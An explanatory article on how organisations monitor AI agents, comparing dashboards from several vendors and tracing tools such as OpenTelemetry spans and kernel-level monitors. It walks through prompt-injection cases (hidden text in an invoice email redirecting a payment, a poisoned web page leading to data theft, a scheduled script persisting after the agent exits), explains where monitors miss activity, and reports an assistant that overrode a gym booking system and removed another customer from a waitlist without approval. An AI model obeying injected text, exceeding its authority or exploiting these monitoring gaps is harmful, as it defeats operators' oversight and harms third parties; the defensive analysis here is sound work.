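# Security monitoring dashboards for AI agents and what they show of behaviour, permissions and risk

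## What is a security monitoring dashboard for AI agents?

A security monitoring dashboard for AI agents is a screen, or set of screens, that shows an organisation which agents are running in its systems, what each is allowed to do, what each has done, and which of those actions need a response. The software behind it collects records from the agents and the systems they touch, searches those records for signs of trouble, and shows staff the results. Security teams have monitored servers, networks and staff accounts this way for some twenty years, and much of that technology also works for agents. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that guidance for Australian government agencies recommends central oversight of agents under the name "control towers".

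### Agents, tool calls and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model returns a request to use one of them. The scaffolding then runs that tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the task ends. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for what it does.

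Without tools, a model can only give the user a list of steps. The user then becomes its hands, as Granados (2026) puts it in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, and has to open the calendar, create the ticket and send the email. Tools save the user that work, but they also remove a person who might have noticed a problem partway through.

A tool call is a request by an agent to run a function. For example, an agent that pays a company's supplier invoices normally makes one tool call to read the email with the invoice, another to look up the supplier in the company's records, and a third to send the payment.

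Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to outside tools and data that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. The specification from Model Context Protocol (2025) defines three parts: a host (the application that contains the model), a client (the connector inside that application) and a server (the service that offers the tools or data). A tool call is a short structured message from client to server. The sample in Model Context Protocol (2026), published with the July revision, contains the method "tools/call", the tool name "search" and one argument, "otters". That revision also requires the tool's name in the message header, so a checkpoint between agent and server can block or count calls without reading the rest of the message. The project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits,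 though downloads are a better measure of developers' interest than of how many agents are in use.

A permission is a right to do something in a system, such as read a mailbox, change a record or move money. Some agents have their own accounts, while others use their user's. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on observing agents at the operating-system level, notes that an agent on a user's machine typically acts with that user's privileges. Passing authority from a user to an agent, or from one agent to another, is called delegation. Under least privilege, an old rule of thumb in security, an account should have only the rights its job needs. Operators often fail to apply this rule to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's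 meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

### Logs, spans and traces

Everything on a dashboard starts as a record written by software. The simplest record is a log, which is a timestamped message. OpenTelemetry, an open project that develops common formats for such records, notes in its *Observability primer* that a log on its own usually lacks context, such as where in the program it was called from. For example, the log "Payment sent, 14:02" doesn't show which task the payment belonged to or what triggered it.

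Spans solve part of this problem. A span records one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, with its name, start and end times, some details, and a link to the step that started it. A trace is the ordered record of everything logged during one task, with the spans nested inside one another. For the invoice agent, the top span covers the whole job, and the model calls and the three tool calls sit beneath it, each with its own duration. Many tools draw this as a waterfall, a stack of horizontal bars that step down and to the right as time passes.

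However, a trace contains only what someone set it up to record. If an agent runs a program, the agent's own log lists the command and the output but, as *AgentSpy* notes, not what the program did in between.

### SIEM and user behaviour analytics

Before AI agents, organisations kept security records mainly in a SIEM (security information and event management) system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as software that collects logs otherwise scattered across a network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and applies rules and filters. Staff query the stored logs, and the results appear as dashboards, reports or alerts.

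A simple rule might raise an alert when one machine produces three failed logins within a minute. Other rules combine records from different places, for example to detect when the same account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. Most of the work is the more tedious task of reconciling records, since one system may label a field "src_ip" and another "sourceAddress", and their clocks may run in different time zones. Coverage matters as much as clever rules, because a company that collects logs from only ten of its twelve directory servers can't see what the other two record.

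User behaviour analytics tries to catch what predefined rules miss by learning what is normal for each account and flagging departures. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a column by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, lists what these profiles track, including the systems a person opens, their usual login pattern, the data they use and their administrative actions. Such a profile can help expose a thief who has the right password but behaves unlike its owner. For example, if an accounts clerk normally opens thirty invoices a day in office hours, the clerk's account draws attention when it copies the whole customer database at three in the morning.

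Around 2015, user behaviour analytics expanded to cover servers, routers and other devices as well as people, and became known as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* recommends it especially against insiders and intruders with an insider's credentials, because their traffic looks authorised and other tools miss it.

Neither method was ever precise. Loose settings miss real incidents, while strict ones raise so many false alarms that staff stop checking them. The Australian Signals Directorate considers too many false alarms the more common problem, because security teams tend to collect too much data.

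### What changes with agents

SIEM rules and behaviour profiles both rely on harmful acts looking different from harmless ones, either because the account had no right to perform them or because the pattern is odd. Both signs are less reliable for AI agents.

An agent logs in with valid credentials and does its work under them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding agents that staff have installed without approval, argues that detection engines tuned on malicious behaviour therefore test for the wrong thing. The relevant test is whether the organisation has authorised the tool, which depends on identity and policy and cannot be determined from behaviour. The paper's evaluation paired an agent with a "behavioural twin", a program that ran the same script through the same command shell with the same pattern of connections and differed only in the remote service it contacted. Any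 detector that looked at behaviour alone had to flag both or neither. The paper's detector separated them by also checking whether the remote address belonged to a language model provider.

This experiment is about telling an agent from an ordinary program, which is a narrower problem than telling a bad action from a good one. But the same limit applies to both, because analysis can't distinguish two runs that leave identical traces.

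The same paper goes too far when it treats an agent's actions as by definition the ones its user asked for. In August 2026 the Australian press reported on an AI assistant whose user wanted gym classes. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The report mentions no attacker, and the agent achieved what the user requested, but the user had approved neither step and the agent could not undo the removal.

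A clerk's behaviour profile becomes more precise over weeks as their habits settle, but an agent can take a different path each time. The Australian Signals Directorate attributes this to randomness in the model, differences in the text it reads and changes in the agent's surroundings, so that even identical prompts may lead to different actions. If one run has three tool calls and the next has eleven, an unusual sequence is weaker evidence that anything is wrong than it would be for a clerk.

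How much weaker baselines are for agents is debatable. Sharad argues in *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* that baselines and anomaly detection, which analysts already use, work on agents too. He writes for Splunk, which sells this kind of software, but he has a point about large deviations. If the invoice agent has never touched a personnel file and opens forty one morning, the order of its tool calls hardly matters.

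The last difference, which has no close parallel in a clerk's account, is that text an agent reads can change what it does. A language model receives its task and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no hard barrier between instructions and data. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent will read, to get the agent to follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Nobody steals a password in such an attack, and the account, the machine and the permissions stay the same.

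A harmful action can look fully authorised because access control checks one request against one account. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that access control cannot assess the chain of delegation through which an agent got its authority, or a series of permitted steps that add up to theft. For example, an agent allowed to open a customer file, summarise it and send email could leak the customer's data without exceeding its permissions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* concludes that security teams must compare an action with the agent's purpose as well as its permissions. This is hard to build because a purpose is much vaguer than a permission.

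In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the responses to NIST's request and found wide agreement that agents bring new threats, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. The respondents were self-selected, so the findings reflect informed opinion and don't measure what works.

### Posture findings and risk events

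Dashboards for agents show both posture findings and risk events. A posture finding is a weakness in how an agent is set up, whether or not anything has happened. A risk event is something an agent did, or something someone did to it, that a rule or detector flags.

One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance contains both a posture finding and a risk event. An organisation gives its software-patching agent write access to the whole file system, which is a posture finding even before the agent installs anything. Later, an insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and its deletion of the logs is a risk event.

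Other posture findings are just as mundane. Infosecurity Magazine describes a personnel agent that only summarises CVs but has a general scripting tool that it could use to send the data anywhere. Another finding is a system that checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result after circumstances have changed. An agent that isn't listed in any inventory is also a finding.

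Staff fix a posture finding by changing a setting, usually without reconstructing anybody's actions. For a risk event, somebody has to read the trace to find out what happened, and perhaps stop the agent first. An empty list of posture findings means that the settings passed whatever checks the operator ran, while an empty list of risk events may mean either that nothing risky happened or that the detectors missed something. The two categories can overlap, as when an agent grants itself a new permission. The act is a risk event, and the resulting permission is a posture finding.

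### From collection to response

A dashboard relies on records from the agent's scaffolding, the tools, the systems that issue credentials and the underlying machines, in formats that only partly match. These records go into a central store, which the agents should not be able to edit. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and the patching agent shows why. Agents also produce long chains of reasoning and a lot of repetitive text, which makes it difficult to extract useful information.

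Rules, baselines and other detectors then run over the stored data and produce the risk events, while separate checks on settings and permissions produce the posture findings. The screen shows these alongside an inventory of agents, and most designs let an analyst open the trace behind an alert. Products differ a good deal in what they display.

The final stage is response, which includes containment, or stopping an incident from spreading, for example by halting a run or revoking a credential. Traditional security teams already automate part of this with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which follows a prepared playbook when a given event occurs. A badly tuned playbook can cut off legitimate users. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests live monitoring, alerts for anomalous or unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and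 a way to interrupt or halt the agent.

Each stage of monitoring adds delay, and agents can work faster than people can watch them, so an alert about a payment may appear after the money has left. Some checks therefore have to run before the tool call, where a rule can allow the call, deny it or ask a person. The dashboard receives a record of the decision. The best way to monitor deployed AI systems is still unsettled, and NIST (2026) records repeated calls for more guidance.

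### The invoice agent

The company's invoice agent receives an email from a supplier it has paid many times. The invoice and the amount are genuine, but someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a few lines in white text on a white background, which a person opening the email wouldn't notice. In those lines, the attacker claims that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells whoever processes the invoice to pay into that account.

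When the agent reads the email, the hidden lines go to the model with the rest of the text. The agent looks up the supplier in the company's records, which list the firm as approved and show the bank account it has used for years. The agent then sends the full amount to the account number in the email, marks the invoice as paid and moves on to the next one.

Three weeks later the supplier writes to ask when it can expect its money.

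## What do operators need to see, and what do current dashboards show?

When the supplier asks about its money, the company has to trace the payment. The bank statement shows when the money left and which account received it, but not why the agent chose that account. To find out, and to handle the next invoice safely, staff need to know who owns the agent, which identity it uses, what it can reach, what it did, what it read beforehand, which rule allowed the payment, and how to stop the agent.

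### Seven questions about an agent

The owner is a named person who answers for what the agent does. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* quotes Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, who argues that the owner should be the business leader who approved the agent's use. If a company names nobody, he says, the job falls to the security team by default. For the invoice agent, the owner would probably be the head of accounts, who knows what a normal payment looks like and can decide whether to suspend the agent.

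An agent's identity is the account or token under which it acts. If the invoice agent uses a clerk's login, the payment system will record that the clerk paid the supplier. Borrowing logins this way is common in software development. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports that 53% of engineers in a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. A borrowed login also makes the agent harder to shut off, because revoking the login locks out the clerk too.

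An agent's effective permissions are everything its roles, tokens and delegated rights together let it do at a given moment. An investigator needs to see the permissions as they stood when the payment went out, because somebody may have changed them in the three weeks since.

If the operator kept a trace, it shows what the agent did, which here would be the usual three tool calls in the usual order. To explain the payment, the operator also needs to know what the agent read beforehand. An article in Infosecurity Magazine on the evidence operators need recommends a provenance record, which lists where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision or entered the agent's memory. Influence is hard to record because a log can show that the hidden lines were in the model's input, but not that they caused the payment. The operator has to infer that, which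 is safe in this case because the account numbers match.

To find the rule that allowed the payment, staff need a record of the policy decision, including which rule was applied to the tool call and the result. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that software outside the model make this decision and record the policy version, the inputs and any human approval. The record might show that the company's rule allowed payments to any approved supplier without checking the account number against the one on file. Staff could then correct the rule.

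A kill switch halts an agent's run and prevents further tool calls, but the agent's credentials may still work for another run, and payments it has already scheduled may still go out. Staff therefore also have to revoke the credentials and cancel queued actions. Infosecurity Magazine recommends testing the whole procedure in advance.

The answers are most useful when the records link to one another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that staff be able to trace each meaningful action to the agent's identity, the person or system that started it, the authorisation in force at the time, and the environment where it ran. That is a lot of record-keeping for an agent that only summarises public documents, and Infosecurity Magazine recommends stronger evidence for agents that can move money, change records, send messages outside the company or access production systems.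 As a simple test, it suggests picking one consequential action that an agent took last week and trying to answer the questions using only existing records.

### What four dashboards show

Microsoft's Security Dashboard for AI has three main pages. According to Microsoft's documentation, the overview page contains summary cards and recommendations that a manager can assign to a colleague. The inventory page lists agents, models, MCP servers and other AI applications. The risk page groups findings under headings such as identity, data security and attack paths, which are chains of weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. Most of the data come from three other Microsoft products: Entra, which manages accounts and access; Defender, which looks for threats and weak settings; and Purview, which tracks sensitive data. The dashboard covers Microsoft's own agents, such as those built in Copilot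 Studio and Foundry, and some from other companies, including ChatGPT and Google Gemini.

If an operator hasn't deployed one of those three products, the dashboard doesn't show the data that product would provide, but it indicates which capability is missing. Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory* directs readers to a separate Foundry screen for an agent's cost, evaluation results and general health.

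Microsoft announced in February that its Security Dashboard for AI was generally available (Lowe, 2026), although the documentation continued to label it a preview. A customer commented under the announcement that the risk area still read "No data available yet" after two weeks of testing. One comment isn't evidence of a widespread fault, but it illustrates why a panel should distinguish missing data from an absence of risk, as this one did.

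Google Cloud shows security findings for agents in a tab of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, its service for building and running agents. Google Cloud's *View security findings* describes five panels, covering risks by severity, active threats, agents with excessive permissions, compliance with security standards, and content violations. The threats panel shows signs of a break-in, such as crypto-mining malware or a compromised agent trying to move into other systems. The permissions panel lists agents with overly broad access and the permissions they haven't used.

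These panels rely on Security Command Center, Google's cloud security service, and the operator has to turn on several of its features first. For example, the panels on content need Model Armor, which checks for malicious inputs and sensitive data. If nobody has configured it, the tab hides these panels behind a banner. A gap that is easier to overlook is that the risks panel includes an agent only if someone has designated it a high-value resource. This panel looks for dangerous combinations, such as an agent with high privileges that is exposed to the public internet. The summary also covers one project at a time, so agents in other projects appear on separate screens.

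GitLab's AI Governance Dashboard serves software teams, whose agents write and change code. In its October 2026 account of the beta, GitLab describes three tiles that count agents, sessions and tool calls over the past seven or thirty days. Cards below show which agents developers use, which projects have the most agent activity, and whom to ask when usage shifts. For GitLab's own Duo agents, staff can open a session and see the developer's prompt, the tools and MCP servers the agent used, the model, and the project it changed. Of the four products, GitLab's dashboard comes closest to showing a full trace.

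The dashboard also covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three outside coding agents that run on developers' own machines. It receives their data only if the developer runs a set-up command that installs hooks, small pieces of code that report what the agent does. A background job sends Cursor and Codex sessions every 30 minutes, so the dashboard can be half an hour behind. In an early version of the set-up code, GitLab asked for consent before writing the Claude Code hooks to a settings file on the developer's machine. A developer who declines or never runs the command presumably leaves no record on the dashboard.

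Records of GitLab's own agents have gaps too. GitLab's *Audit AI events* explains that GitLab doesn't store these records until an administrator turns storage on. Some automated workflows record only details such as timing, model and tool names, not the prompts or the content the tools returned. A company that runs its own gateway between agents and GitLab must also configure the gateway to forward events, or the dashboard will record none.

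What a dashboard shows also depends on the software version. GitLab's development record *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta* (DAP stands for Duo Agent Platform) limits the dashboard in version 19.4 to GitLab's own agents and schedules outside agents for 19.5. The same change fixed two lists that had ignored the chosen filter. Without the fix, the dashboard would have shown tiles that counted only GitLab's agents beside lists that covered every agent.

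Palo Alto Networks' SaaS Agent Security scans the agent platforms an operator has connected to it. The company's *Risk Recommendations* lists thirteen types of risk that can appear in the product's recommendations panel, each with a severity level. Most are posture findings, such as an agent with no authentication, or an agent unused for over 30 days that may still hold working tokens. Only one, a user's attempt to inject a malicious prompt, is clearly a risk event. The product looks for such attempts in the past 30 days of chat transcripts. As the company describes it, this check covers what users type, so the hidden lines in the supplier's email might not trigger it.

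The panel sensibly reports several gaps in its own monitoring. It produces a finding when the scanner's credentials expire or when the scans don't cover a connected application, and a high-severity finding when an agent can change data but has no audit log. However, the scans run only on connected platforms, so an agent on an unconnected platform produces no finding.

The table compares the four products on the seven questions. "Not listed" means the company's documentation of the dashboard doesn't mention the item, though another of the company's products may provide it.

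| Question | Microsoft | Google Cloud | GitLab | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Not listed | Not listed | The developer who ran each session, who may not be the owner | Not listed |
| Which identity does it use? | Identity and access risks, from Entra | Identities of agents with excessive permissions | Usually a service account, plus the person who started the session | Flags missing or weak authentication, and agents that don't use their user's permissions |
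| What can it reach? | Attack paths and access risks | Unused permissions of flagged agents | Projects and MCP servers it has used, not all it could use | Excessive rights in connected applications; access to sensitive knowledge bases |
| What did it do? | Activity involving sensitive or labelled content, opened in Purview | Detected threats and content violations | Tool calls, model and project, by session | Not listed, apart from flagged chats |
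| What did it read beforehand? | Sensitive or labelled content only | Flagged inputs only | Prompts and tool responses, where GitLab keeps the content | Which knowledge bases it can access, not what it read |
| Which rule allowed it? | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed; approval rules have their own settings | Not listed |
| How can staff stop it? | Links to other Microsoft products | Help with fixing settings | Cancel the session on another page | Written advice, such as disabling the agent |

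None of the four dashboards is documented as answering the question about rules. Neighbouring products do have such rules. For example, Microsoft offers conditional access for agents in Entra, and GitLab by default lets its agents read without approval but requires approval before they write or delete. GitLab also records changes to these rules. But of the eleven kinds of event in GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)*, none is specifically for recording whether a rule allowed a tool call. An investigator would see that the tool ran, but would have to use the rules in force that day to work out whether the call was allowed.

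Stopping an agent also usually means leaving the dashboard. In GitLab, staff cancel a running session from the project's list of sessions, and GitLab notes that nobody can resume a cancelled session. The separate page matters less if staff know where the control is and have permission to use it, which is another reason to rehearse.

### What operators say they can see

Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers about AI in their organisations, and the trade press covered the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 35% claimed visibility but didn't say they could see and audit every action.

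The two answers can both be true. A company can know that its invoice agent connects to the payment system without having a record of each payment and the reason for it. But a board that hears its security chief claim "visibility" may assume the company has that record too.

TechRadar's *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* identifies the survey as Illumio's own study. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits from results that show weak control. The figures are also self-reported, so they show what decision-makers believe about their organisations and how much the answer depends on the question, but not what share of agents' actions an investigator could recover. Even 49% may be too high, because people who have never tried to reconstruct an agent's run may not know that their records are incomplete.

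Other surveys report very different numbers. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* covers a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders by Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security company. Only 23% reported full visibility into their agents, and the researchers considered even that a likely overestimate. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that 63% of 600 security chiefs surveyed by the vendor Trellix said they lacked sufficient visibility into how employees use AI tools. The samples and questions differ too much to rank or average these results, so any single figure for how many companies can "see" their agents should be quoted with the survey question.

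Survey questions about specific events are somewhat more informative than questions about confidence. In a survey that the vendor Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least half reported both. This may not be as bad as it sounds, because a company that finds unknown agents has been looking for them.

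Palo Alto Networks, which sells one of the four products above, asked organisations about failed investigations. Help Net Security reports that 40% had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, rising to 46% in finance. The other 60% presumably include any that had never needed to try, so they could not necessarily all do it.

### Should visibility or enforcement come first?

An article in The Hacker News that promotes Token Security's products argues that an inventory of agents without enforcement gives companies false confidence. An inventory can show that an agent exists, but not whether its access is appropriate, whether its behaviour fits its purpose, or when someone should revoke its permissions. The article says this problem is worse for agents than for servers or ordinary accounts because staff create and share agents so quickly. It describes finding the agents as a necessary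 first step, but not a sufficient one.

There is some evidence that IT and security leaders are overconfident about their agents' permissions. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey of 202 such leaders for the vendor Cequence. In the survey, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% had done the work to make sure. The survey doesn't show that inventories caused this confidence, and some of the confident respondents may not have had an inventory.

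Enforcement seems to lag behind. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11% said they automatically block actions outside an agent's scope, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry, which would not have prevented the invoice loss.

Nandakumara goes further than The Hacker News, arguing that companies don't need a complete inventory before they start enforcing limits. He advises them to begin with the agent that can access data they must not lose, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and restrict it to those. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so the limits hold even when the agent misbehaves. He plausibly explains that companies delay because it is hard to know what a new agent should be allowed to do and nobody wants to break something useful. They plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but he says they rarely get around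 to it.

The argument for starting with visibility is that operators can't restrict an agent they don't know about. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents are spreading faster than some companies can see them, and Microsoft's guidance treats the inventory as a precondition for assessing any risk. The finding that 82% discovered unknown agents supports this argument. Nandakumara's short list would do nothing about an agent that a salesperson connected to the customer database last week. A limit on the database itself might stop that agent and reveal it through the refused connection, but not if the agent used the salesperson's own login.

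Writing good rules also requires knowing what an agent normally does. One of The Hacker News's sample rules would let a finance agent generate reports but not initiate payments. That rule would have prevented the theft, but it would also have made the invoice agent useless, because paying invoices is its job. The company needs a narrower rule, such as allowing payments only to the account on file.

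All these parties sell what they recommend, and none of them compares companies that began with an inventory against companies that began with limits. Much of the disagreement is about which to do first, and that can differ from one agent to the next. The company already knows its invoice agent exists and can send money, so it can restrict the agent's payments to accounts on file while it searches for unknown agents.

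## Where do the data come from, and what does each source miss?

A dashboard for agents can draw on records from four sources: the framework the agent runs in, the gateway its requests pass through, the operating system of its machine, and the services it calls.

### The agent framework

Code inside the framework, the agent's scaffolding, can record the whole exchange, including the prompt, the model's reply, each tool call and the result.

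That record stops where the framework hands work to another program, such as a script. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight*, a paper on monitoring agents from the operating system, that a single shell command can escape it.

Most of the ongoing work is upkeep, because frameworks change often and the recording code has to be updated to match. Some products have recording built in, but they export different kinds of data. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, VS Code Copilot exports full traces, OpenAI Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code exports log events and metrics, with traces still in beta. If a company wrote its own tools, its developers may have to add the recording code by hand.

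### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry publishes semantic conventions, which are agreed names for spans and their attributes (the labelled details each span carries). The conventions for generative AI began with model calls and now cover agents, tools and MCP.

The create_agent span records when an agent is set up, usually on a remote service, and includes the agent's name, identifier and version. The invoke_agent span covers one run of the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives it a conversation identifier, the model's name and token counts (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes). Within that run, each tool call gets an execute_tool span with the tool's name and type, an identifier for the call, and an error type if the call failed. Each model call also gets a span, usually named "chat" followed by the model's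 name.

The conventions also set a requirement level for each attribute. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the only attribute that every tool span must have is the operation name. Tool call arguments and results, prompts, and model replies are all opt-in, so the software leaves them out unless the operator asks for them. OpenTelemetry made them opt-in because they are often sensitive and large. Keeping them can raise storage costs, create regulatory problems, and expose user data to staff who need only operational data.

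An operator who wants the content can record it on the spans themselves, but Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* warns that anyone with access to the traces can then read it. For production systems with sensitive or bulky data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere under separate access controls and putting a reference on the span. Leaving content out is a sensible default for a developer looking for a slow tool call, but it's a serious problem for someone investigating a prompt injection, who needs the content as evidence.

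For tools called through MCP, the conventions add the method name, the session identifier, the protocol version and the address of any resource the agent read. The client and the server each produce a span for the same call. If the framework has already made a tool span, the MCP code should add its details to that span so that the call isn't counted twice.

Secondary sources disagree on whether the conventions are final, and OpenTelemetry's own pages do not show that they are. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* labels the whole set "Development" and says a new transition plan will come before anything becomes stable. OpenTelemetry's later notice, *Moved*, only sends readers to a separate repository, which Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found still labelled Development on August 21, with no official release. Yet Business Tech Navigator reports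 that OpenTelemetry has released a stable specification, and CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) claims that the spans for model calls "exited experimental" early in the year.

The label matters because names can still change. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a dashboard query that searches only for the old name will miss spans from newer software.

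### The invoice run in spans

With default settings, the invoice agent's run might produce the list below. The values are invented, and the payment tool is the only one behind an MCP server. Each "missing" note marks information that an investigator would want but the span doesn't contain.

- `invoke_agent invoice-agent`: `gen_ai.conversation.id = inv-2291`, `gen_ai.request.model = example-model`. Missing: who or what started the run.
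  - `chat example-model`: `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1140`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]`.
  - `execute_tool read_email`: `gen_ai.tool.name = read_email`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_1`. Missing: the email, with its hidden lines.
  - `chat example-model`: `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1890`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]`.
  - `execute_tool find_supplier`: `gen_ai.tool.name = find_supplier`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_2`. Missing: the bank account on file.
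  - `chat example-model`: `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 2060`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]`. Missing: why the model used the account number from the email.
  - `tools/call send_payment` (client): `mcp.method.name = tools/call`, `gen_ai.tool.name = send_payment`. Missing: the amount, the receiving account and the rule that allowed the payment.
    - `tools/call send_payment` (server): the same call, as the payment tool's server recorded it.
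  - `chat example-model`: `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 2110`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]`.

Nothing in this list looks wrong, because a legitimate invoice would produce the same spans in the same order, perhaps with a few dozen fewer tokens.

If the company had turned on content capture, the email span would contain the hidden lines, the supplier span the account on file, and the payment span the attacker's account number. An investigator could compare the three and find the fraud in minutes. The spans still wouldn't show why the model acted as it did because, as Wang notes, they don't expose a model's private reasoning. The company would also have to add its own field for the policy decision, which none of the attributes above covers.

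### The gateway

A gateway is a server that sits between agents and the models or tools they use. It can record which model an agent requested, which one responded, how long the response took, how many tokens it used and what it cost. A gateway for MCP traffic can record tool calls in the same way. One installation can cover many applications, so teams don't each have to build their own logging.

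Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, acknowledges that a gateway has no record of activity that doesn't pass through it, including planning inside the application, local tools, document retrieval and calls that bypass it. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the monitoring company Datadog checked its own systems and found agents and other applications that sent requests straight to providers such as OpenAI, so an inventory built from gateway traffic would have left them out.

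A gateway is also one more program for the operator to run and secure. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that companies use as a proxy between their applications and model providers. Levine and colleagues note that a company couldn't have determined from a list of models alone which of its applications depended on those versions.

### The operating system

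Programs must go through the operating system's core, the kernel, to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. Linux's eBPF feature lets an administrator attach small, safety-checked programs to these operations. A monitor built on eBPF can record what a script does after the agent framework stops tracking it, without changes to the agent's code.

Kernel records alone have the opposite weakness to framework records. They include every file an agent writes but not the request that led to the write, so a legitimate script and a malicious one can look alike.

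Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to close this gap by recording both the agent's exchanges with the model and its actions on the system. One part attaches to the encryption library and copies the messages the agent sends to the model before they are encrypted, and the replies after they are decrypted. Another part records kernel events from the agent and every program it starts. AgentSight then matches the two streams on three signals: whether the agent's own process started the program, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply reappears in the action. A second language model then checks the combined record for signs of an attack.

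In one test, the agent had to download and build a program. The project's README file directed it to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed them to the second model. That model gave the run a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated task. The researchers designed this single attack themselves and report no false-alarm rate. The second model also reads the attacker's text. Levine and colleagues warn that such text can influence a model that reviews stored conversations, although a reviewer without tools can't act on it.

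To measure AgentSight's overhead, Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 2.9% longer on average with AgentSight. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later timed AgentSight alongside their own system on similar tasks, five times each.

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 test | AgentSight, 2026 test | AgentLoupe, 2026 test |
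|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to know a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Mean | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The two averages for AgentSight agree, which is reassuring because the second team was presenting a rival tool and had no reason to favour AgentSight. The figures for single tasks are less reliable. With one of its functions switched off, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster than no monitoring, so differences of about a percentage point may be noise. None of these figures includes the cost of the second language model.

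Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe because AgentSight follows only the agent and the programs it starts. In their main example, an attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The agent then exits. An hour later, the machine's own scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight can't link that connection to the agent, because the scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent and an hour is far outside AgentSight's half-second window.

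AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label and attaches that label to any file the agent writes. When another program opens or runs the file, the label passes to that program. In the scheduler test, the labels traced the connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. In another test, they linked a session that planted a malicious instruction in a file to a later session that read the file and obeyed it.

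Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss these attacks, but they leave a side-by-side test to future work. They also haven't measured how often labels spread to programs that shouldn't have them or fail to reach programs that should.

Operators must install kernel monitoring on the agent's machine, so they normally cannot use it for agents that a vendor hosts. AgentSight and AgentLoupe also copy model traffic, so they collect the sensitive text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

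### A credential that leaked before the model saw any text

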